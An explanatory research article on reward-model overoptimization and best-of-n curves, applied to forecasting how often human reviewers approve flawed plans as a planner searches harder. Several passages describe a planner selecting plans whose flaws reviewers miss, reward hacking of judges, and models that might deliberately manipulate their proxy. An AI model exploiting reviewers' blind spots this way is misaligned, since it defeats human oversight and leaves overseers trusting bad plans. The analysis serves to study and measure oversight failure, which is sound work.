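# Estimating how false approvals grow with search from best-of-n and reward-model overoptimization curves

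## The quantity to be estimated

Many AI systems choose their outputs by maximizing a score that only approximates what people want. A little of this optimization usually improves the outputs, but more can make them worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Experiments on language models have measured the effect closely enough to fit curves of true quality against the amount of search. One possible use of these curves is to forecast how often people will approve bad plans as the system proposing them searches harder.

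### Plans and the people who approve them

In this setting, a planner proposes plans, human reviewers approve or reject them, and something else carries out the approved ones. Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends a similar arrangement, which he calls "open agency", for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. Generative models produce many different proposals, critics help select among them, and other agents carry out the chosen one within a budget and a schedule. The roles stay separate even if one very capable model fills several of them. Drexler treats discarding most proposals as routine.

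A small version already exists in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can show its user a plan and wait for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of those plans but only 3% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action.

A planner that writes a thousand plans, submits the one most likely to pass and discards the rest is selecting for approval, whereas a planner that writes only one passes on whatever flaws that plan happens to have. A plan can earn approval by being good or by having a flaw that reviewers don't see, and the planner need not understand its reviewers to select for such flaws. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that keeping the high scorers is enough to make an error common that was rare in the model's ordinary output. Wahi's example comes from revising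 a prompt rather than from sampling. The revision raised an automated judge's pass rate for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by borrowing the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

Human reviewers can miss defects too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects.

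### Proxy, gold and the amount of search

The experiments behind the curves use two scores. The proxy reward is the score that the system maximizes. It is usually the output of a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. The gold reward is the score that the experimenters treat as the truth. Fitting the curves takes many gold scores, and human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of humans. They trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, on its labels to serve as proxies. The proxy–gold gap is the proxy reward of the selected output minus its gold reward.

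That gap is meaningful only when the two scores share a scale, and even then it may be harmless. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus a constant, as in Wahi's example, the gap exists at every level of search, but the proxy still ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting on it does no harm.

In the experiments, the gold reward stands in for human judgment, and a trained model approximates it. In plan review, human approval is itself the imperfect score, and it approximates whether the plan is any good. Gao and colleagues state that their setup leaves out the mismatch between human labels and what people intend. False approvals come from that mismatch, so the curves apply to human reviewers only by analogy.

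The experiments raise the proxy reward in two ways. Both start from a base policy, which is the model's distribution over outputs before any selection or training against the proxy. Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely, so even a single draw from the trained model reflects the optimization.

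Gao and colleagues' data include the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy reward was a sponge, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and the gold reward was back up at 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the clean trends appear in averages over many questions.

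To put a number on the amount of search, researchers usually measure how far the optimized distribution π has moved from the base policy π₀. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

The average is over outputs y drawn from π, and the logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the special case of a system that keeps drawing from the base policy until it gets an output in some fixed subset. Its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability, so restricting a model to a subset with probability 1/100 gives a divergence of 4.6 nats.

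Best-of-n has a formula of its own:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

To derive the formula, we rank every possible output under the proxy, with rank u running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank of a single draw from the base policy is uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). This density is also the ratio π/π₀ at rank u. Averaged over the best of n draws, its logarithm is log n + (n−1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n under the same distribution, the result is log n − (n−1)/n.

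The formula gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10.0 for n = 60,000, so sampling sixty times as many candidates adds roughly four nats. A forecast about "more search" therefore has to be explicit about whether search is measured in candidates or nats, because a large increase in one can be a small increase in the other.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, although much of the literature treats it as exact. If a model has only two possible outputs, equally likely, best-of-n can do no more than pick the better one every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice. If no output has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ,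 so at n = 1,000 the formula is guaranteed to be accurate to a hundredth of a nat once δ is below about five in a billion. A plan several paragraphs long will normally meet that condition, but a choice from a short menu of options will not.

### Three ways to count false approvals

The question "How often do reviewers approve bad plans?" has at least three answers. Suppose a planner's base policy produces 1,000 candidate plans in the following proportions, and reviewers review them all.

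| Kind of plan | Candidates | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Bad, with a flaw reviewers usually notice | 398 | 78 | 320 |
| Bad, with a flaw reviewers always miss | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 620 | 380 |

The false-approval rate, P(approve given bad), is the share of bad plans that reviewers approve, which is 80 of 400, or 20%. The bad share of approved plans, P(bad given approve), is 80 of 620, or 12.9%. The selected-error probability is the chance that the plan put forward is both bad and approved. If the planner submits one candidate at random, this chance is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. Work on automated checkers uses other names. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls the false-approval rate the false positive rate, and its "precision" is one minus the bad share.

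People who test reviewers generally measure the false-approval rate, because they can plant bad items and count how many are approved. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 143 times, so the false-approval rate was about 86%. The 39% rejection rate for plans is none of the three quantities, because nobody knows how many of those plans were bad. People affected by the results care more about the bad share, or about the selected-error probability if their concern is harm per task attempted.

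With search, the planner draws n fresh candidates for each task in the proportions given in the table, ranks them by a proxy, and submits only the top one. In this example, the proxy shares the reviewers' blind spot and ranks plans with the always-missed flaw first, good plans second and plans with noticeable flaws last. The submitted plan has the always-missed flaw if at least one candidate has it, with probability 1 − 0.998^n. It has a noticeable flaw only if every candidate does, with probability 0.398^n.

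At n = 5, the false-approval rate has tripled from 20% to 60%, while the bad share has dropped from 12.9% to 1.3% and the selected-error probability from 8% to 1.2%. Search has removed nearly all the bad plans, but about half of those that remain have the flaw that reviewers always miss, up from one in 200 before. At n = 100, the false-approval rate is almost 100%, the bad share has risen to 20%, and the selected-error probability has risen to 18%. At n = 1,000, the bad share is 88% and the selected-error probability is 86%. The reviewers have not changed, but their false-approval rate rises because it is an average over the bad plans that reach them, and search changes which bad plans those are.

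The result in this example depends on where the blind spot falls in the proxy's score range. If the proxy had ranked the good plans above both kinds of bad plan, more search would have driven the error rate to zero. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the general result that, as n grows, the chance that the top-scoring candidate is correct approaches the share of correct candidates at the top of the score range. That share may be higher or lower than the average among accepted candidates, and ordinary testing rarely samples the upper tail of scores that determines it. For example, 100 bad plans drawn at random from this base policy would include none with the always-missed flaw about 61% of the time.

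A harder task can also raise the share of approved plans that are bad without changing the false-approval rate. If reviewers still approve 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, but only 100 of the planner's 1,000 candidates are good, they approve 90 good plans and 180 bad ones, so two thirds of the approved plans are bad. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect for automatically checked solutions to mathematics problems. At a fixed false-approval rate, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises with the number of attempts a problem needs before one passes.

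Or suppose the planner doesn't rank candidates and submits random ones until one is approved. On the original task, the false-approval rate stays at 20% and the bad share at 12.9%, while the selected-error probability rises from 8% toward 12.9% as the planner gets more attempts. This is also very mild optimization. If 62% of candidates pass, the KL divergence is at most 0.48 nats under OpenAI's rule for subsets, however many attempts the planner gets.

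It helps to write the selected-error probability as a product. Let b(n) be the chance that the submitted plan is bad after a search over n candidates, and f(n) the false-approval rate on the bad plans that such a search submits. Then

selected-error probability = b(n) · f(n)

and, with t(n) for the approval rate on good plans,

bad share = b(n)·f(n) / [ b(n)·f(n) + (1 − b(n))·t(n) ]

A forecast needs both b(n) and f(n). An overoptimization curve supplies neither directly, since what it records is average gold reward.

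### From a curve to a forecast

Someone who wants to predict false approvals from published curves has to do the following:

1. Measure how gold reward changes as selection on a proxy gets heavier, and fit a curve.
2. Place the planner's search on the same scale as the search in the experiment.
3. Convert a gap between average rewards into a probability of approving a bad plan.
4. Allow for several reviewers, some of whom will miss the same flaws.
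5. Put human reviewers where the experiment had a reward model.
6. Extend the result to more search than anyone has measured.
7. Allow for a planner that reasons about what its reviewers will miss, instead of sampling blindly.

Each link can fail while the others hold. A curve may fit its own experiment well and still have no valid conversion into approval errors, for instance because the average hides a flaw as rare as the one in the table. Gao and colleagues warn about several of the links. They found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. OpenAI had already made this point, writing that "not all nats are equal." Gao and colleagues also expected that their laws might break down once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which the models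 they tested in 2022 were too weak to do.

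## Measuring how true quality responds to selection on a proxy

A forecast starts from a measured curve of gold reward against the amount of search. Fitting this curve takes many gold scores, partly because neighbouring points differ only slightly.

### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues took their 6-billion-parameter gold model from InstructGPT, an instruction-following version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They left out two smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

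The policies, the models that write the responses, had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters and had already been trained on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized them against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the results with the gold model.

To put the scores on one scale, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. They then rescaled each proxy's scores so that the preference probabilities implied by its score differences matched the gold model's as closely as possible. This doesn't change which output best-of-n selects, because the ranking stays the same.

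A learned gold model has flaws, and a proxy trained on its labels can inherit them. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on Reddit votes for short stories, then used smaller judges that learned from it to train story-writing policies. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage opened with the same line. The gold model also rated policies trained with one kind of judge well above those trained with another, but a separate 235-billion-parameter judge preferred the higher-rated policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Gold reward can therefore keep rising when a policy exploits a flaw that the gold model and proxy share, and the measured gap between proxy and gold reward then understates the gap between proxy reward and true quality. Gao and colleagues list correlation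 between reward models among the reasons their setup might not carry over to real use.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the square root of KL divergence, d = √KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance close to the base policy. Two simple formulas fitted the averages well. For best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

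R is the average gold reward, which is zero at the base policy. The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they erode. Both must be fitted separately for each method and each proxy.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying candidates, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula must be wrong very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version extrapolated worse.

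To find the best-of-n peak, set the derivative α − 2βd to zero. This gives

d* = α/(2β), with gold reward α²/(4β)

One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak and not its height. For reinforcement learning the derivative is α − β log d − β, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with gold reward β·d*

The best-of-n curve falls back to the base policy's level at twice the peak's d, or four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve falls back to that level at e times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

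Gao and colleagues show α and β only in plots, so the following example uses made-up best-of-n values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15.

| Candidates n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Ten candidates already give five sixths of the possible gain. The peak is also very flat, since the gain falls by only βx² at a distance x from it. Going from 147 candidates to 1,000 reduces the gain by 0.03, which a small experiment could easily miss.

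Gold reward passes through 0.50 at n = 10 and again at about n = 7,500. Average output quality is the same at both points, but the outputs may fail in different ways. At n = 10, most of the shortfall may come from mediocre outputs, while at n = 7,500 most of it may come from a few outputs that score very well on the proxy but are terrible. Reviewers might catch the mediocre outputs much more often than the terrible ones.

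The proxy reward was harder to fit than the gold reward. Under both methods it eventually grows roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line did not fit the best-of-n scores well because they bend slightly. Fits made at low KL also underestimated the proxy reward at high KL. A forecast of the gap between the two rewards therefore contains errors from both fits, and the proxy fit is the worse of the two. With best-of-n, anyone who can draw n candidates can avoid the proxy fit by measuring the proxy reward at that n, which requires no gold labels.

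### When the curve has another shape

True quality need not rise and then fall as selection on the proxy increases. With Wahi's constant-offset proxy, for instance, it never declines. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four shapes for best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. They state a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

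The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. It holds if average true quality, plotted against proxy rank, changes direction at most once. The planner in the earlier example, whose best-ranked plans had a flaw that reviewers always miss, meets that condition. But if one plan in a million scored even higher and was good, the chance that the submitted plan is good would rise from 60% at n = 1 to 98% at n = 5, fall to 14% at n = 1,000, and rise back above 99% by n = 5 million. Rare kinds of plan at the very top of the ranking can make the curve change direction again, and a curve measured at moderate n contains almost no information about these plans.

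### What moves the curve

Gao and colleagues fixed the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and found that both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had smaller β. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same α for every proxy size and vary only β.

The formula for the reinforcement-learning peak has β inside an exponential, so a small error in estimating β can badly misplace the peak. For example, if β falls from a third of α to a quarter, the KL divergence at the peak grows by a factor of 7.4 and the gold reward there about doubles.

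More training data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β followed no trend as clean as the one for proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing, and repeating the same data barely lowered the validation loss. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, close to the 0.693 expected from chance, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not pass the threshold with much less data than small ones, although Gao and colleagues had seen other results internally and warn that this may be a quirk of the setup.

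The evidence is mixed on whether a proxy's accuracy on a fixed test predicts how well it withstands optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are about equally robust, whatever mix of model size and data produced that loss. Raychev and colleagues found that accuracy was a poor guide when they compared judges that give only a verdict with judges that write out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained policies that reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy was also a better trainer than a later version of itself with 82.3%. The two types of judge learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, the reviewers that score best on a fixed set of plans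 may not hold up best against a planner that optimizes against them.

The policy-size result matters most for a planner that improves while its reviewers stay the same. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The proxy–gold gap was also almost the same. These results held with both a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit a given proxy sooner.

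Two policy sizes are weak evidence for a trend, but later researchers have relied on the result. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which pairs a 7-billion-parameter gold model with much smaller proxies, cites it to justify testing a policy with only 410 million parameters. Raychev and colleagues tested four policy sizes and found that the effect of size depended on the judge. When they trained against a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating near step 130 and the 4-billion one near step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460. With a verdict-only judge, larger policies did better. These peaks are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence, so a larger policy could peak earlier because it moves further with each step. In Gao and colleagues' experiment,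 though, the larger policy had moved less after the same number of steps. A forecast that assumes the gap is independent of the planner's ability therefore relies on a result that held for one kind of proxy at two sizes.

Developers commonly keep a policy near its starting point during reinforcement learning by adding a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from that point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping training early would, but did not improve gold reward at any given divergence. It did raise proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two, so they left the penalty out of their other runs. They caution that the result may depend on training settings.

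Distance from the base policy is at best a rough guide to where a proxy can be trusted. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared a KL penalty with a method that confines the policy to the region where the reward model has training data. With that method, gold reward did not decline even at large divergences, while the KL penalty failed to prevent a decline at smaller ones. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reach a given true reward at a lower divergence, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). So if true reward peaks at 4 nats with one proxy, 4 nats may not be a safe limit for another.

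### Why gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, so selecting on it also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is usually not the best player.

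The simplest model has a proxy X̂ = X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

E[X | X̂ = x] = x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, three quarters of any gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. The gap between proxy and gold reward keeps growing with selection, but gold reward never falls. Since gold reward did fall in the experiments, Gao and colleagues concluded that something other than this kind of noise was involved.

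They mainly blame *extremal* Goodhart, in which selection moves the outputs into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in a proxy's training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

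On this reading, the regressional effect is the difference between the slope of the proxy reward and α, and the extremal effect is mostly the β term. Suppose that the proxy reward in the worked example rises by 0.8 for each unit of d, while α is 0.6. The gap is then

0.2d + 0.15d²

At n = 10 the gap is 0.45, and slightly more than half of it is regressional. At n = 1,000 the gap is 1.37, and nearly two thirds of it is extremal. The extremal part, which is harder to anticipate, therefore grows faster.

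The split has a practical consequence for proxies that developers retrain on fresh labels as training proceeds. Suppose reinforcement learning covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

Retraining thus adds βd log k, which reduces the loss from the β term but does not change the regressional part. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

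Independent errors can also cause a decline if they have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, selecting for ever higher proxy reward eventually brings average quality back to the base policy's level, because nearly every top score then comes from a huge error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with power-law errors, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores. Kwa and colleagues also proved that under heavy tails a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence while being no better than the base policy, so a KL limit gives no protection.

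Kwa and colleagues checked the tails of two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave scores that looked close to normally distributed on 16,000 responses from a chat model. Kwa and colleagues also proved that light-tailed errors independent of true quality cannot cause overoptimization if true quality has no upper limit. They therefore attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues saw to a dependence between error and quality, in which the outputs that the proxy overrates most are worse than average.

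Such a dependence can be subtle. In one of their examples, the proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right but makes large, unbiased errors on middling ones. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling outputs, because only their scores can be raised by error.

The sign of the gold reward distinguishes some of these cases. Independent error, however heavy its tail, can never lower average quality below the base policy's level, because a better output always has at least as good a chance of selection as a worse one. Gold reward below zero, the base policy's level, would therefore mean that features that raise the proxy score are associated with low quality. Both 2022 formulas fall below zero without limit as d grows. In plan review, a negative gold reward would correspond to a planner whose most persuasive plans are worse than its average plan.

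### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy without a separate reward model. They adjust the policy so that preferred responses have a higher probability, relative to the base policy, than rejected ones. The change in a response's log-probability from the base policy serves as an implicit reward.

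Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization occurs even when there is no separate score to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each at seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rates served in place of gold reward. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Where the constraint was loose, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. IPO was less prone to the decline than the other two methods.

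The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula apart from a constant, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls on a square-root scale, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right. The choice matters for extrapolation because the quadratic in d eventually falls much faster.

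This happens because the preference data constrain the model so little. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt, three possible responses and two conflicting comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. DPO's objective requires only that these two responses gain or lose probability equally. Splitting all the probability between them satisfies it, but so does moving nearly all of it to the third response, which appears in no comparison. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so they also leave DPO free to move probability to responses that were never compared.

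Smaller models did worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from the base policy under the same constraint and began to overoptimize almost at once. Its implicit reward also tracked response length much more closely. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size, because in a direct alignment algorithm the same network is both the policy and the reward model, so a smaller policy also means a weaker proxy.

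### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons available and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

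√min(log M, K)

In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a possible answer with probability p. The base policy picks among the possible answers without knowing their rewards, while the optimized policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes. Its gain over the base policy, Δ, then obeys

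Δ ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof consists of two separate bounds. One comes from the KL budget. For any t > 0, a standard inequality limits how far a change of distribution can raise an average:

tΔ ≤ K + log E₀[exp(t(R − μ))]

Here R is the gold reward of the chosen response, and E₀ is the average under the base policy. For normal rewards, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. If we divide by t and set t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the bound, we get Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

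The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to the prompt. Nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining responses from one another, so each has an expected reward of μ. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of the roughly 2pM possible answers in the data. The expected maximum of that many normal variables is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the extra 1 allows for the option of gaining nothing.

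Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and so rank them completely. The policy can then choose the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. When K and the amount of relevant data are both large, this comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound.

The reviewer's information therefore limits the gain from search, and this limit rises very slowly with more data. If every response suits the prompt (p = 1), the limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, an increase of 37% for 500 times as much data.

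To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The rule still fit well when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with a smoother reweighting of the candidates. The trend also continued smoothly down to 600 comparisons, well below the 2,000 at which the 2022 proxies started to learn.

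Log M did nearly as well for the smallest proxy, explaining 99.0%, and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. Such a close result is expected because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, as M goes from 600 to 300,000, and a square root is almost a straight line over so short a range. The square root of log M predicted significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The gold rewards in the experiment were not quite normal, so the rule can still work when its assumptions don't hold exactly. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences or with policies changed by training.

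The new law and the 2022 curves both rise with √K at first. If gold rewards are normal with a variance of one, the first bound is a straight line in d with slope √2, so α in the older formulas cannot exceed about 1.41. But the new law includes no decline. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the achievable gain stays level, because a policy need not use all of a larger KL budget. Best-of-n, however, always uses all its candidates. The theory also assumes an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Selecting on such a proxy opens no gap on average between proxy score and gold reward, but selecting on a trained proxy does.

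The law therefore gives the height of the peak, which is α²/(4β) in the best-of-n formula, but doesn't describe what happens to a planner that searches past it. Aouad and colleagues could find each peak because they had gold scores at every n. A planner that has only its reviewers' approval can't find the peak this way, because the proxy reward keeps rising.

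## Comparing amounts of search across methods

To use a measured curve, a forecaster has to find the point on it that matches how much the planner searches. This is fairly easy if the planner and the experiment use the same search method, but hard otherwise, because every common unit of search leaves out something that affects which plans get selected.

### Four units of search

The number of candidates is the easiest to record, but it doesn't show how strictly the planner chooses among them. In soft best-of-n, for instance, the planner picks one of n candidates at random, favouring those with high scores. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a candidate's chance is proportional to exp(s · score), then, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove,

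KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−s)) )

With 1,000 candidates and s = 1, the KL divergence is at most 1.0 nat, compared with 5.9 for ordinary best-of-1,000.

The count also understates selection in stages. Suppose a planner writes a plan in five parts, each time writing 16 versions of the next part and keeping the best. It writes only 80 pieces of text, but can make a particular plan up to 16⁵, or about a million, times more likely. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing block by block generally gives a similar tradeoff between reward and KL with a tenth as many candidates.

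Bits, defined as log₂ n, work better for searches with several stages because they add across stages. Best-of-16 is 4 bits, so the five-part planner uses 20 bits. Bits also make search easy to compare with rarity. A flaw found in one plan in a million is 19.9 bits rare, and best-of-60,000 is 15.9 bits of search. The search is 4 bits short, so its chance of drawing a plan with the flaw is about 2⁻⁴, or 6%. But bits don't show how strictly the planner chooses any better than the raw count does, and they don't apply to reinforcement learning, which has no n.

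KL divergence applies to both methods, but it counts every change in the outputs, including changes that don't affect the plan. Suppose a model can produce only three plans, all equally likely, and can word each in billions of ways. Best-of-1,000 then has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, of which the choice of plan accounts for at most log 3, or 1.1 nats, and wording accounts for the rest.

The last common unit for measuring search is the proxy score that the search reaches. This requires neither a candidate count nor the base policy's probabilities, but each proxy has its own scale. The same average score can come from uniformly good outputs or from a few extreme ones. A pass/fail score stops rising with more search once every submitted plan passes.

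### When the best-of-n formula is exact

Comparisons between methods usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n with the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which in general gives only an upper bound. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) shows that the formula is exact if every output has a different score and the scores vary continuously, so that no two draws tie.

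The limit in the earlier two-output example holds more generally. If the top-scoring output has probability ε under the base policy, the true divergence stays near log(1/ε) once n is far above 1/ε. With ε = 1% and n = 60,000, the true divergence is 4.6 nats, but the formula gives 10.0. Beirami and colleagues found the formula clearly too high at n of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

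The true divergence can also level off and then rise again. In one example from Beirami and colleagues, the three best outputs have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, with the rarest scoring highest. The divergence rises again around n = 1,000 and n = 100,000, as the search starts to find the rarer outputs. They propose an estimator based on the selected output's probability under the base policy, which stayed close to the true divergence in their tests.

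The formula can overstate best-of-n's KL but not understate it, so any error makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is. Correcting that error would increase best-of-n's advantage over reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning spends more KL

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for both the initial improvement and the later decline. The KL of best-of-n grows only with log n. In PPO, each step modifies the policy left by the previous one, and without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

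Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. Reinforcement-learning runs also don't all follow the same curve on this scale, because a KL penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL divergence without raising gold reward. Proxy reward is still a better scale than KL divergence for forecasters who must use one method's curve to predict the other's.

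The extra KL is not inherent in reinforcement learning's objective. For a given KL budget, the policy with the highest average proxy reward r has the form

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

where λ depends on the budget. Best-of-n often comes close to this optimum. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports trials with random models and rewards in which the divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 nats, for n up to 1,000 and more than 1,000 possible outputs. Khalaf and colleagues came within 0.007 nats of the optimal KL with a variant that draws a random number of candidates, when the score is a percentile rank.

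*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that the match is perfect for a single output only when the reward equals a constant plus a multiple of log u, where u is the output's rank between 0 and 1. Then exp(r/λ) is proportional to a power of u, as is the best-of-n density n·u^(n−1). Such rewards bunch just below a maximum, so no output scores far above the rest.

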